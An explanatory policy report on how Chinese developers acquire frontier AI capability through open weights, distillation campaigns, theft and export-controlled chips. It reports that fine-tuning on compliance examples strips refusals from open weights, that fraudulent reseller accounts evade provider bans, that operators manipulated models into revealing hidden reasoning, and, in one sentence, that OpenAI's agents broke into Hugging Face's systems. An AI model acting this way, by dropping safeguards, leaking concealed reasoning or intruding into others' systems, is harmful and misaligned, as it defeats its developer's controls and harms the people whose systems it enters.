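# How China could obtain frontier AI models: open release, theft and domestic development

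## What a frontier model is made of and the ways it can change hands

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. In 2026 most of the companies that make them are American, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Just Security, an online journal of law and national security, estimates that Chinese developers have lagged by about seven months on average since 2023. The United States government has tried since 2022 to hold Chinese developers back, mainly by restricting the chips they can buy, and American AI companies have closed their services to customers in China, but the lag has stayed short.

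China could obtain frontier AI models in several ways, which don't exclude one another. Chinese engineers are good at building models, and they can download models that other companies publish. American companies say that some Chinese rivals have collected the answers of American models in bulk and trained on them. Thieves have also taken trade secrets from American companies. Each of these gives a developer something different, and to understand the difference, you need to know what goes into a model and what comes out.

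### Chips, data, methods and people

Training starts from a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. In the first phase, pre-training, the developer feeds in an enormous amount of text, including much of the public internet, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers until the function is good at predicting what comes next in the text. In the second phase, post-training, the model learns to imitate good worked solutions, then attempts hard problems while the algorithm reinforces whatever led to a right answer. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes the phases as a flywheel, because a stronger base model (the product of pre-training) solves more of the hard problems, and its solutions can go into the pre-training of the next model.

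All of this is arithmetic, and developers count it. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb for pre-training is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and the tokens are the word fragments of the training text. Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If each chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second, 10,000 chips would finish in about 17 days and 1,000 chips in about 174. A developer with few chips, or slow ones, can therefore still train a large model, but each training run takes longer, so it can attempt fewer of them.

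Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, lists chips, data and algorithms as the three inputs. (Helen Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.) The data include trillions of words of scraped text, as well as smaller, costlier collections of examples written by experts, rankings of rival answers, and text from other AI models. Outsiders can steal these collections too. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, a company that supplies training data to leading American developers, and Toner thinks much of it could be used to train advanced models.

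The algorithms, or methods, include the design of the model, the order of the training steps and much practical know-how. Toner notes that a valuable secret may fit into a single sentence, which someone can copy from an internal message or remember when changing jobs. Skilled staff therefore count as a separate ingredient.

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, found that chips and staff were the two largest costs for models such as GPT-4 and Gemini, at tens of millions of dollars each, while energy was only 2–6% of the total. They estimated that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, the cost rises almost sixfold in two years, so a company that acquires this year's best model would still have to spend much more to train its successor.

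### Weights and answers

Training a model produces its weights, the numbers that the model learned. Toner estimates that a leading model's weights fill a file of several terabytes. Anyone with that file and enough chips can run and modify the model without the research team, the months of work or the money that went into making it.

An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer publishes for anyone to download. A closed model's weights stay on servers run by its developer or a cloud partner, and customers can use the model only through a chat application or an API (application programming interface, the channel through which one program sends requests to another).

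A developer that openly releases a model gives up control of it. *Çinli yapay zekâlar kullanımda zirvedeler ama gelir üretmekte zorlanıyorlar*, DonanımHaber's Turkish account of figures from the research institute Epoch AI, gives the example of GLM-5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.AI. On 16 September 2026, eight providers offered it on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Some charged less than Z.AI, and over one 24-hour period outside providers handled 75% of the model's traffic there.

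Companies decide model by model whether to publish the weights. Alibaba announced in August 2026 that it would publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, a first for its top line of models. Three months later it released a preview of the successor, Qwen4-Max, to subscribers only and had announced no plan to publish its weights, the Korean news site OhmyNews reported in *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*.

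Holding the weights doesn't remove the need for chips, either. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, owns its models, yet in November 2026 it capped free users' daily use and conversation length. OhmyNews, in *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식*, attributed the caps to a shortage of chips and data centres.

### Use, possession and the ability to build the next one

A Chinese developer might therefore gain use of a model, possession of its weights, or the ability to build the next one. These are different, though people often conflate them.

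Suppose a small software company in Shanghai built a translation tool on OpenAI's API in 2023. China was not on OpenAI's list of supported countries, and the Chinese authorities had long blocked ChatGPT, but the API still worked there. GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China* describes it as a back door that Chinese developers relied on. OpenAI then announced that it would block traffic from unsupported countries starting 9 July 2024, as Caixin reported in *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024). The tool stops working that day. The company keeps any answers it saved, but it has no weights, training data, training method or chips, and it knows no more about how to make a language model than it did before.

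Possessing a model's weights is more secure than having access through a provider. Nobody can switch off a downloaded file, and the holder can adapt the model or use it to produce training data without a provider watching. But the eight companies that sold GLM-5 did not learn how to make GLM-6 by selling it. Weights don't come with the training text or a record of failed experiments, and they become outdated as others release better models. Building a model requires all the ingredients at once, but of the three gains, only the ability to build lets a developer keep producing newer models. The three gains overlap somewhat, because having a strong model makes the next one easier to build, as does a large enough collection of a model's saved answers.

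The leading American developers do not sell access to their models in China. Anthropic wrote in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that it offers no commercial access to Claude there, for national security reasons, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) had closed the subsidiary loophole by barring any entity more than 50% owned by companies from unsupported regions, wherever it operates. OpenAI's list of supported countries still omits China. Google's list for the Gemini API omits it too, but the exclusion is less explicit because the page refers readers in unlisted countries to Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform.

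Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) credits the absence of ChatGPT with spurring the growth of home-grown models from Alibaba and Baidu, presumably an unintended effect of these bars. The bars have also created a trade in access, in which resellers called transfer stations pass requests on to an American model and hide where the requests come from. Some of their customers presumably just want to use Claude, and *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the American policy group SCSP, cautions that a relay of this kind doesn't prove that all its customers are training models.

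### The routes

The saved answers matter because of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Most distillation is ordinary business. Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models this way from larger Gemini models, and academics use the technique routinely. CNAS describes four ways in which a developer can put a stronger model to work:

- writing new training examples
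- spelling out its reasoning step by step, for the student to imitate
- cleaning errors out of existing data
- grading the student's attempts during post-training

The dispute is over distillation campaigns, in which a developer collects a rival model's outputs on a large scale for training, in violation of the provider's terms of use. In February 2026, Anthropic alone attributed more than 16 million exchanges to three Chinese companies. Toner says distillation can speed up or replace some stages of development but cannot be used to steal a whole model. The developer still needs a base model and chips to train on. Anthropic stresses that extraction at scale requires advanced chips, whereas CNAS points out that the American provider's hardware generates the data, which spares the Chinese developer's own. Both can be true, because the developer saves chips on producing the data but still needs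 them for training.

| Route | What the developer obtains | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Downloading open weights | A working model that nobody can recall | Chips to run it; the data and methods behind it; any model whose maker keeps it closed |
| Distillation | Training data that carry some of a stronger model's skill | The weights; a base model; chips for training; secure access to the teacher |
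| Theft of know-how | Designs, training methods or chip plans | The weights; chips; staff who can put the secrets to use |
| Theft of weights | A complete closed model, perhaps an unreleased one | Chips to run it; the data and methods for a successor |
| Domestic development with bought, home-made or rented chips | The model and the ability to build the next one | A secure supply of enough good chips |

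The last row covers several different cases. A Chinese developer may buy chips under an American licence or from smugglers, and either supply can be cut off. It may also rent chips in somebody else's data centre and use them over a network. This remote access lasts as long as the owner and the owner's government allow it. Chips made in China would remove both risks if China could make enough of them and they were good enough. Alibaba's chief executive said in November 2026 that the company was already training its next Qwen model on chips from its subsidiary T-Head, but OhmyNews noted that Alibaba had disclosed neither the scale nor the performance. Stolen chip designs are of limited use because the thief still needs a leading-edge factory, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC runs nearly all of those.

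A developer can also combine routes, or benefit from another developer's use of them. CNAS observes that once one Chinese company's model has gained capabilities from an American model, other Chinese companies can distil freely from that company's model.

### The Chinese developers

Six names recur. In September 2026 the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, published an advisory on distillation campaigns together with the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA, and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists the companies in it:

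- DeepSeek, the company of Liang Wenfeng, makes the V and R series of models. It took no outside investment until June 2026, and by October it was raising at least $12 billion more with the backing of the internet group Tencent, according to Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*.
- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, makes the Qwen models and designs chips of its own.
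- Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models, among them Kimi K3.
- Z.AI, formerly Zhipu, makes the GLM models.
- MiniMax makes the M series, and claims that its M2.7 helped with its own training.
- StepFun, a start-up, makes the Step models.

Caixin reported in *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) that the agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' AI strategy. Toner had testified five months earlier that distillation was unlikely to be even the main reason Chinese developers follow so closely.

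The list leaves out some large developers, such as Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. It also omits revenue, where the gap is wide. Epoch AI's estimates for September 2026, as reported by DonanımHaber, put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion. They put the combined AI revenue of ByteDance and the six companies above, excluding StepFun, at about $11 billion.

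### Export controls

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence before certain goods, software or technical information may go to certain countries, users or uses. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs most of these controls on commercial technology. It also keeps the Entity List, which names organisations that may receive controlled American goods only under licence. American controls on AI chips for China date from 7 October 2022, when BIS put the original rule on public display (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). The American chip designers Nvidia and AMD had received notices about particular chips in late August, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer-Related Export Controls and End-Use Controls*. Of the ingredients of a frontier model, the October rule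 covered advanced chips, along with computers that contain them and equipment for making chips. BIS gave China's military use of such chips as the reason, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022). The rule also restricted what American citizens and companies may do to help Chinese chipmakers, and Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls* says it included new "foreign direct product" rules. Rules of that type extend American control to goods that factories abroad make with American technology, so they can apply to a chip plant in Taiwan.

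## American open-weight models used in China

Meta began publishing the weights of its Llama models in 2023, and Chinese researchers downloaded them. The best-known model built on them is ChatBIT, a chatbot that six researchers described in a June 2024 paper. It was meant to gather and process intelligence and help with operational decisions. Two of the researchers' three institutions belong to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, reported on the paper for Reuters that November, during an American debate over whether companies should publish weights.

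### ChatBIT and Yi

The researchers further trained a Llama model with 13 billion parameters on 100,000 records of military dialogue. Pomfret and Pang call the model Llama 2 13B and date it to February 2023, but the first Llama came out that month, and Epoch AI dates Llama 2 to July. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* calls it only "Llama-13B", so the team may have used the older model. Either model was weak by the standards of the time. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, Llama 2-13B scores 105 and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 126.

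The researchers claimed that ChatBIT beat some models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4. They did not explain how they measured this or say whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service, and Reuters could not confirm its capabilities. The paper is good evidence that PLA researchers were adapting American weights, but it gives little reason to think the PLA gained much from doing so.

Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called the 100,000 records a drop in the ocean next to the trillions of tokens that most models train on. Meta had an interest in playing the matter down, and she was comparing the data for further training with the data for pre-training, which Meta had already paid for. If each record ran to 500 tokens, one pass over all of them would take about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP by the rule of thumb for training compute, roughly a forty-thousandth of what Epoch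 AI estimates for the original training of Llama 2-13B. A single chip sustaining 400 trillion operations a second would finish in under three hours, and export controls on chips couldn't realistically prevent training on that scale. Pineau is right, though, that so little data can't have made the model much more capable. It probably learned the vocabulary and the expected style of answer.

Pomfret and Pang also found a paper in which two researchers at AVIC, a Chinese aviation company that the US government considers tied to the PLA, said they had used Llama 2 to train strategies for airborne electronic jamming. Another paper described Llama as an aid to policing.

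Meta's terms prohibited military use, espionage and weapons development, and the company told Reuters that any use by the PLA was unauthorised. However, Meta had little means of enforcing those terms. It could not monitor traffic or close accounts, as the developer of a closed model can. In principle it could have sued a Chinese military institute for breach of licence, but presumably to no effect.

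01.AI, a Beijing start-up, released Yi-34B in November 2023 using Llama's architecture, meaning the layout of the mathematical function before any training. 01.AI acknowledged this and said it had trained the weights itself from scratch. Epoch AI estimates that the training took 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, about three quarters of its estimate for the largest Llama 2. Using Llama's architecture saved 01.AI some design work, but the company still had to supply the data, chips and staff. Yi-34B scores 117 on the ECI, compared with 113 for the largest Llama 2, although the margins of error overlap.

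A Chinese company had thus matched Meta's published weights within four months. In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, whose base model scores 133, well above the original GPT-4. Chinese developers had less and less reason to start from Llama. Meta also changed course by offering Muse Spark only as a service in April 2026, though it published the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer, that August.

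### What a download allows

An institute in Beijing can download an open-weight model and run it on machines with no internet connection, so that nobody outside the institute sees the questions or the answers.

The institute can then continue the training, as the ChatBIT team did. Further training can also remove safeguards. In a closed service, the model has usually been trained to refuse certain requests, and filters on the developer's servers check inputs and outputs. Only the learned refusals come with the weights, and because they are a product of training, a modest amount of further training on examples of compliance can undo them.

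The institute can also distil the model into one of its own. It needs no transfer station for this, and it can see every step of the model's reasoning. Anthropic now makes its closed models summarise their reasoning so that the text is less useful to rivals, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

The institute still can't repeat the work, because the developer normally withholds the training data and code (ChinaTalk, *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, 2026). The licence may also impose limits, since open weights don't necessarily come with an unrestricted right to modify and redistribute them (Shivam, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, 2026).

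How many chips the institute needs depends on the size of the model. At two bytes per parameter, a 13-billion-parameter model takes up 26 gigabytes and fits on one good graphics card. A 2-trillion-parameter model takes up 2,000 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter, so it would need 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, says the hardware to run the most capable open models at full capacity costs millions of dollars. A well-funded laboratory can afford that, but serving a whole country takes many such sets of chips, and American export controls affect how many a Chinese company can get.

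### gpt-oss and the size of the lag

In August 2025 OpenAI published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and the larger gpt-oss-120b. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, lists the smaller one among the models that the agencies accuse Moonshot of distilling. Most of the others are closed, and the agencies say Moonshot broke the providers' terms of use to reach them. But Moonshot could have downloaded gpt-oss-20b, and Epoch AI classes its licence as unrestricted. It is hard to see what rule Moonshot would have broken by distilling it, or how OpenAI could have prevented this except by not publishing the model.

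Moonshot also probably gained little that it couldn't have gotten from a Chinese model. Epoch AI scored gpt-oss-120b below a Qwen model that Alibaba had released eleven days earlier.

| Model | Developer | Version released | Weights | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | Closed | 126.0 |
| Llama 2-13B | Meta | July 2023 | Open | 105.3 |
| Llama 2-70B | Meta | July 2023 | Open | 113.1 |
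| Yi-34B | 01.AI | November 2023 | Open | 117.4 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Alibaba | July 2025 | Open | 145.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | Open | 140.8 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | Closed | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | April 2026 | Open | 151.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | April 2026 | Closed | 158.2 |

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it found the last date on which the strongest open model then available would have matched the frontier. Because ECI scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from resampled benchmark results and counted an open model as matching an older leader if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. This threshold favours the open model, and the lag grows to six months if the open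 model's score has to be higher outright.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why the gap between open and closed models may be wider than measured. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more to the public ones, and closed companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private benchmarks can underrate Chinese models, because testers often run them through outside hosting companies and a poor host can lower the score.

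Government testers got similar results. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, judged Z.AI's GLM-5.2 of June 2026 to be about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, a lag of six months. The UK's AI Security Institute looked only at skills useful for cyberattacks, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimates that GLM-5.2 trails by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for earlier open models. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a lag of 6–7 months for the same kind of skills, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. Four months looks like the low end, and about six seems a fair overall figure.

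### Chinese weights in American products

The strongest open models in these comparisons are Chinese. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it was released. Some American companies still publish weights, as Google did with Gemma 4, but developers who want the best downloadable model will now often choose a Chinese one.

Tom's Hardware, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that the American start-up Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data for its own model, Inkling. This is also distillation, but Epoch AI classes Kimi K2.5's licence as unrestricted, so Thinking Machines did not need permission. If the American agencies are right that Moonshot trained the earlier Kimi K2 on answers from GPT-4o, some of what Inkling learned from Kimi may have come from OpenAI.

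Other companies use the Chinese models as they are. Z.AI sells its models through Amazon Web Services, the American cloud provider. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) think that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can now handle many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich.

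### Whether Beijing will keep allowing it

The Chinese government could stop this supply. In July 2026 officials discussed limits on foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). The same month President Xi Jinping called for "open source and openness" in a speech that also asked for security and control. Webster argued in August that Beijing had not decided how to balance openness with control. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests might push Beijing towards control, but he doubts that fear of dissidents will, because the state watches its domestic internet closely enough to trace anyone who tried to use a downloaded model to organise.

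On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of export-controlled technologies. Sending the core technology of a large model abroad, weights included, would require a licence if the model met any one of three conditions:

- it took at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train, the threshold that an American rule of January 2025, since rescinded, also used
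- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety

ChinaTalk checked the released Chinese models against these conditions. None has reached 10²⁶ FLOP, and the largest used about a fifth of that. Four have at least 2 trillion parameters, including Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. The ranking condition is the vaguest, because the draft doesn't name a ranking body and a top-ten place on a single narrow measure might be enough.

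Read strictly, the draft would end the open release of China's best models, but it has wide exceptions. It doesn't cover weights that are already public, so nobody would have to withdraw Kimi K3. ChinaTalk notes that this gives companies a reason to rush out large models before the rule is final. Access through an API or a website doesn't count as an export either. The ministry promises streamlined procedures, such as automatic licensing, for new open releases, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China*, from the Chinese state press, describes this as approval on filing. The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) warns companies not to rely on these arrangements until the final list and its procedures take effect.

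Under a rule already in force since 16 October, anyone exporting a technology on the draft list must first register with the ministry, although Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) describes the range of activities covered as unsettled. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered their open releases and overseas licences by 22 October, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), which cites a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster. The account also said that companies could continue business as usual (Stan, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, 2026). The consultation closed on 15 November, and in early December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the list as a proposal.

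Beijing has not banned open release, but it now has a register of who releases which models and may soon be able to block releases by refusing a licence. Some developers have meanwhile become more careful. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber skills of their newest models before release. Alibaba released a subscriber-only preview of Qwen4-Max a month after the draft. No public evidence shows that the government ordered any of this, and Alibaba may equally have wanted the revenue.

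### The argument over restricting open weights

The American government has so far decided against restricting open weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, concluded in July 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify limits, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to publish open models. When the White House later set up a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models for cyber risk, it left out open models, according to The Next Web.

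People who favour restrictions start from the fact that a developer cannot recall a model once its weights are published, whereas it can block a dangerous ability in a closed model the same day testers find it. There is already evidence of harm. Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3 could turn public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Ding and Anderson cite a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

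Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, replies that defenders use the same models, and that a system which stops one attack can then stop millions more. A critic quoted by The Next Web finds this overstated, because hospitals can't change their tactics in a week as ransomware gangs can. The critic seems right about hospitals. But the models in both examples are Chinese, so an American restriction would not have kept either off the internet.

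The best argument against restricting open releases to hold China back is that Chinese developers already had a higher-scoring open model when OpenAI published gpt-oss. If OpenAI had kept the weights private, Moonshot would have lost one minor source of training data. American start-ups and foreign customers would have had one fewer of the few American alternatives to Qwen and Kimi, and would have depended even more on what Beijing allows Chinese companies to publish.

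The argument applies only to models that are no better than those already public. If OpenAI or Anthropic published the weights of its best model tomorrow, every Chinese company with enough chips could run it the same day, and China's lag of about six months would disappear, at least until the next closed release. Chinese developers could also train their own models on its outputs, including its full reasoning, without risking an account ban. The ChatBIT team used a model far below the frontier, so their case is weak evidence about the effects of releasing a frontier model.

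Both sides can accept the NTIA's question of how much risk a release adds to what people can already do without it. The answer depends on the best Chinese open model available at the time. A rule based on this question would let American companies publish only what a Chinese developer had already matched, which would leave the United States permanently second in open models. If Beijing then stopped its own companies from publishing, the limit on American releases would stop rising.

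## The distillation campaigns against American models

Even if a company keeps its model's weights on its own servers, a rival can train on the answers it sells. In September 2026 Anthropic attributed about 190 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) with its Claude models to five Chinese developers. The Chinese government rejects such accusations.

### Learning from another model's text

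Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the model in training the student. A language model writes one token at a time. Before each one it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. In the fullest form of distillation, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's whole list of probabilities. The training algorithm adjusts the student to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

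L = −Σₜ Σᵥ p(v | t) × log q(v | t)

The index t runs over the positions in the text and v over the vocabulary. p(v | t) is the probability that the teacher gives to token v given the text before position t, and q(v | t) is the student's probability for the same token. Suppose the text so far is "take the tablets with" and the teacher gives 60% to "food", 30% to "water" and 10% to "milk". A student that gives them 40%, 40% and 20% has a loss of 0.99 at this position. The loss falls to its minimum of 0.90 when the student's percentages match the teacher's.

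A customer of a closed service sees only the token that the teacher picked, so the loss reduces to

L = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | t)

where yₜ is the token that appears in the answer. Averaged over many answers, this second loss equals the first, because each token turns up as often as the teacher's probabilities dictate. But the student needs many answers to learn what one list would have shown it at once. If the answer contains "food", nothing in it reveals that "water" was half as likely. Some services report the probabilities of a few leading candidates, though not of the whole vocabulary, and two companies' models usually split words into tokens differently, so the lists wouldn't line up anyway. Training on sampled text has none of these complications. The second loss is the one that developers already use in pre-training, and they can apply it to text from any source.

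The simplest way to use the text is to have the student imitate it as worked answers. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* describes a November 2024 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University said they selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with GPT-4o mini. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this appeals to teams short of computing power because they can reuse the answer to one expensive query.

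Reasoning traces, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer, are more useful for training another model than answers alone. The answer to a hard mathematics problem may be a single number, whereas the trace contains the attempts and corrections that led to it. OpenAI hid o1's traces from the start, though Fortune (2025) pointed out that the step-by-step style of the visible answers might be enough to train a rival. Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind answers Claude had already completed. Such a reconstruction may differ from how Claude reached the answer, but another model can still learn from it.

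A teacher model can also supply the problems. For reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which the student attempts hard problems, the developer needs tens of thousands of distinct tasks and a way to check the results. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes Z.AI using Claude to write tasks, solutions and tests, and Xiaomi using it to rebuild the software environments from users' coding sessions. Where no program can check the result, the teacher can grade it. DeepSeek had Claude score answers against marking schemes, which Anthropic interpreted as a source of rewards for reinforcement learning. A grade of only a few tokens can help train the student on an attempt thousands of tokens long.

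### Transfer stations

NSA, CISA and FBI say the Chinese companies sent requests through the American developers' own APIs, cloud providers, aggregators that hide who the customer is, and grey-market resellers known as transfer stations. The companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers, which saved money.

According to Anthropic, the operators of transfer stations open thousands of accounts under false identities and pay with fake or stolen cards, or use API keys stolen from legitimate customers. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed requests from distillers with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one account, another took its place.

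Some developers acquired text from Claude without querying it themselves. Operators of transfer stations often save their customers' exchanges and sell them, and Anthropic says SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought such records through data vendors. It also says MiniMax used a shell company to set up a reseller that offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Because the reseller offers no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own, Anthropic infers that its purpose was to collect exchanges for training.

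Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek silently forwarded their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as those of their own models. By its account, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period, through a network of 5,380 accounts. This gives a developer real users' questions along with Claude's answers, and presumably makes its customers more satisfied.

The customers probably didn't know that an American company was receiving their data. Anthropic thinks one of Moonshot's users belonged to the PLA. The user loaded surveillance footage of one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked whether the person was behaving abnormally. Through DeepSeek, Anthropic received working credentials for a Russian government database.

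### The disclosures

In January 2025, just after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI said that DeepSeek might have trained on its data. Fortune noted at the time that OpenAI could hardly prove this without seeing DeepSeek's internal records. In a letter to the House Select Committee on China dated 12 February 2026, OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect American models' outputs automatically and had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, according to Just Security. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes another passage, in which OpenAI said Chinese developers had moved beyond collecting reasoning traces to multi-stage processes that combined data generation, data cleaning and training on preferences.

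Anthropic gave the first counts eleven days later. It reported 16 million exchanges with Claude, sent through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

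In a letter dated 10 June, Anthropic told two senators that operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used almost 25,000 accounts to generate 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. Alibaba had no comment, according to Eastland's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model*.

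Anthropic's September report named seven Chinese companies and gave counts for five of them. Each daily average in the last column is the company's count divided by the number of days it covers.

| Developer | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 | Period of the September count | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July 2026 | 1.6 million |
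| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July 2026 | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 | 860,000 |
| Z.AI | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | – | 0.4 million | 20 days in March and April 2026 | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | – | – |

The totals can't be used to rank the companies because they cover such different periods. DeepSeek's count is about half of Moonshot's, but it covers only two weeks, and its daily average was more than three times as high. Alibaba's 151 million also can't be added to the 28.8 million in the June letter, because the two counts overlap in May and early June. Subtracting the smaller count from the larger gives a lower bound of about 122 million exchanges for the eight weeks after 5 June, or 2.2 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day during the period the letter covers.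 The campaign evidently continued after the accusation, and either Alibaba more than tripled its traffic or Anthropic later found earlier traffic that it had missed.

In their joint advisory the same month, the NSA, CISA and FBI extended the accusation to models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. They gave no count per company, only "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" since late 2024.

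OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an attempt to extract the reasoning that the company hides from customers. The attempt began in the first week of July. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing the hidden text, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database. According to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI*, OpenAI saw 16,000 such requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and later found over 15,000 users with similar prompts. OpenAI shut the campaign down by 28 July.

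OpenAI believes people associated with Moonshot were at the core of the campaign, but it isn't sure that all the operators belonged to the same group. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* points out that OpenAI did not report how many attempts succeeded, which models they targeted or how many of the users had links to Moonshot. The requests peaked a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, so those made at the peak can't have helped train it.

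### How much text the largest campaign yielded

Alibaba's campaign, the largest that Anthropic has measured, involved 151 million exchanges. If they averaged 2,000 tokens each, which is only an assumption, the campaign would have yielded about 0.3 trillion tokens, or about 2% of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. At an assumed price of $25 per million, those tokens would have cost roughly $7.5 million.

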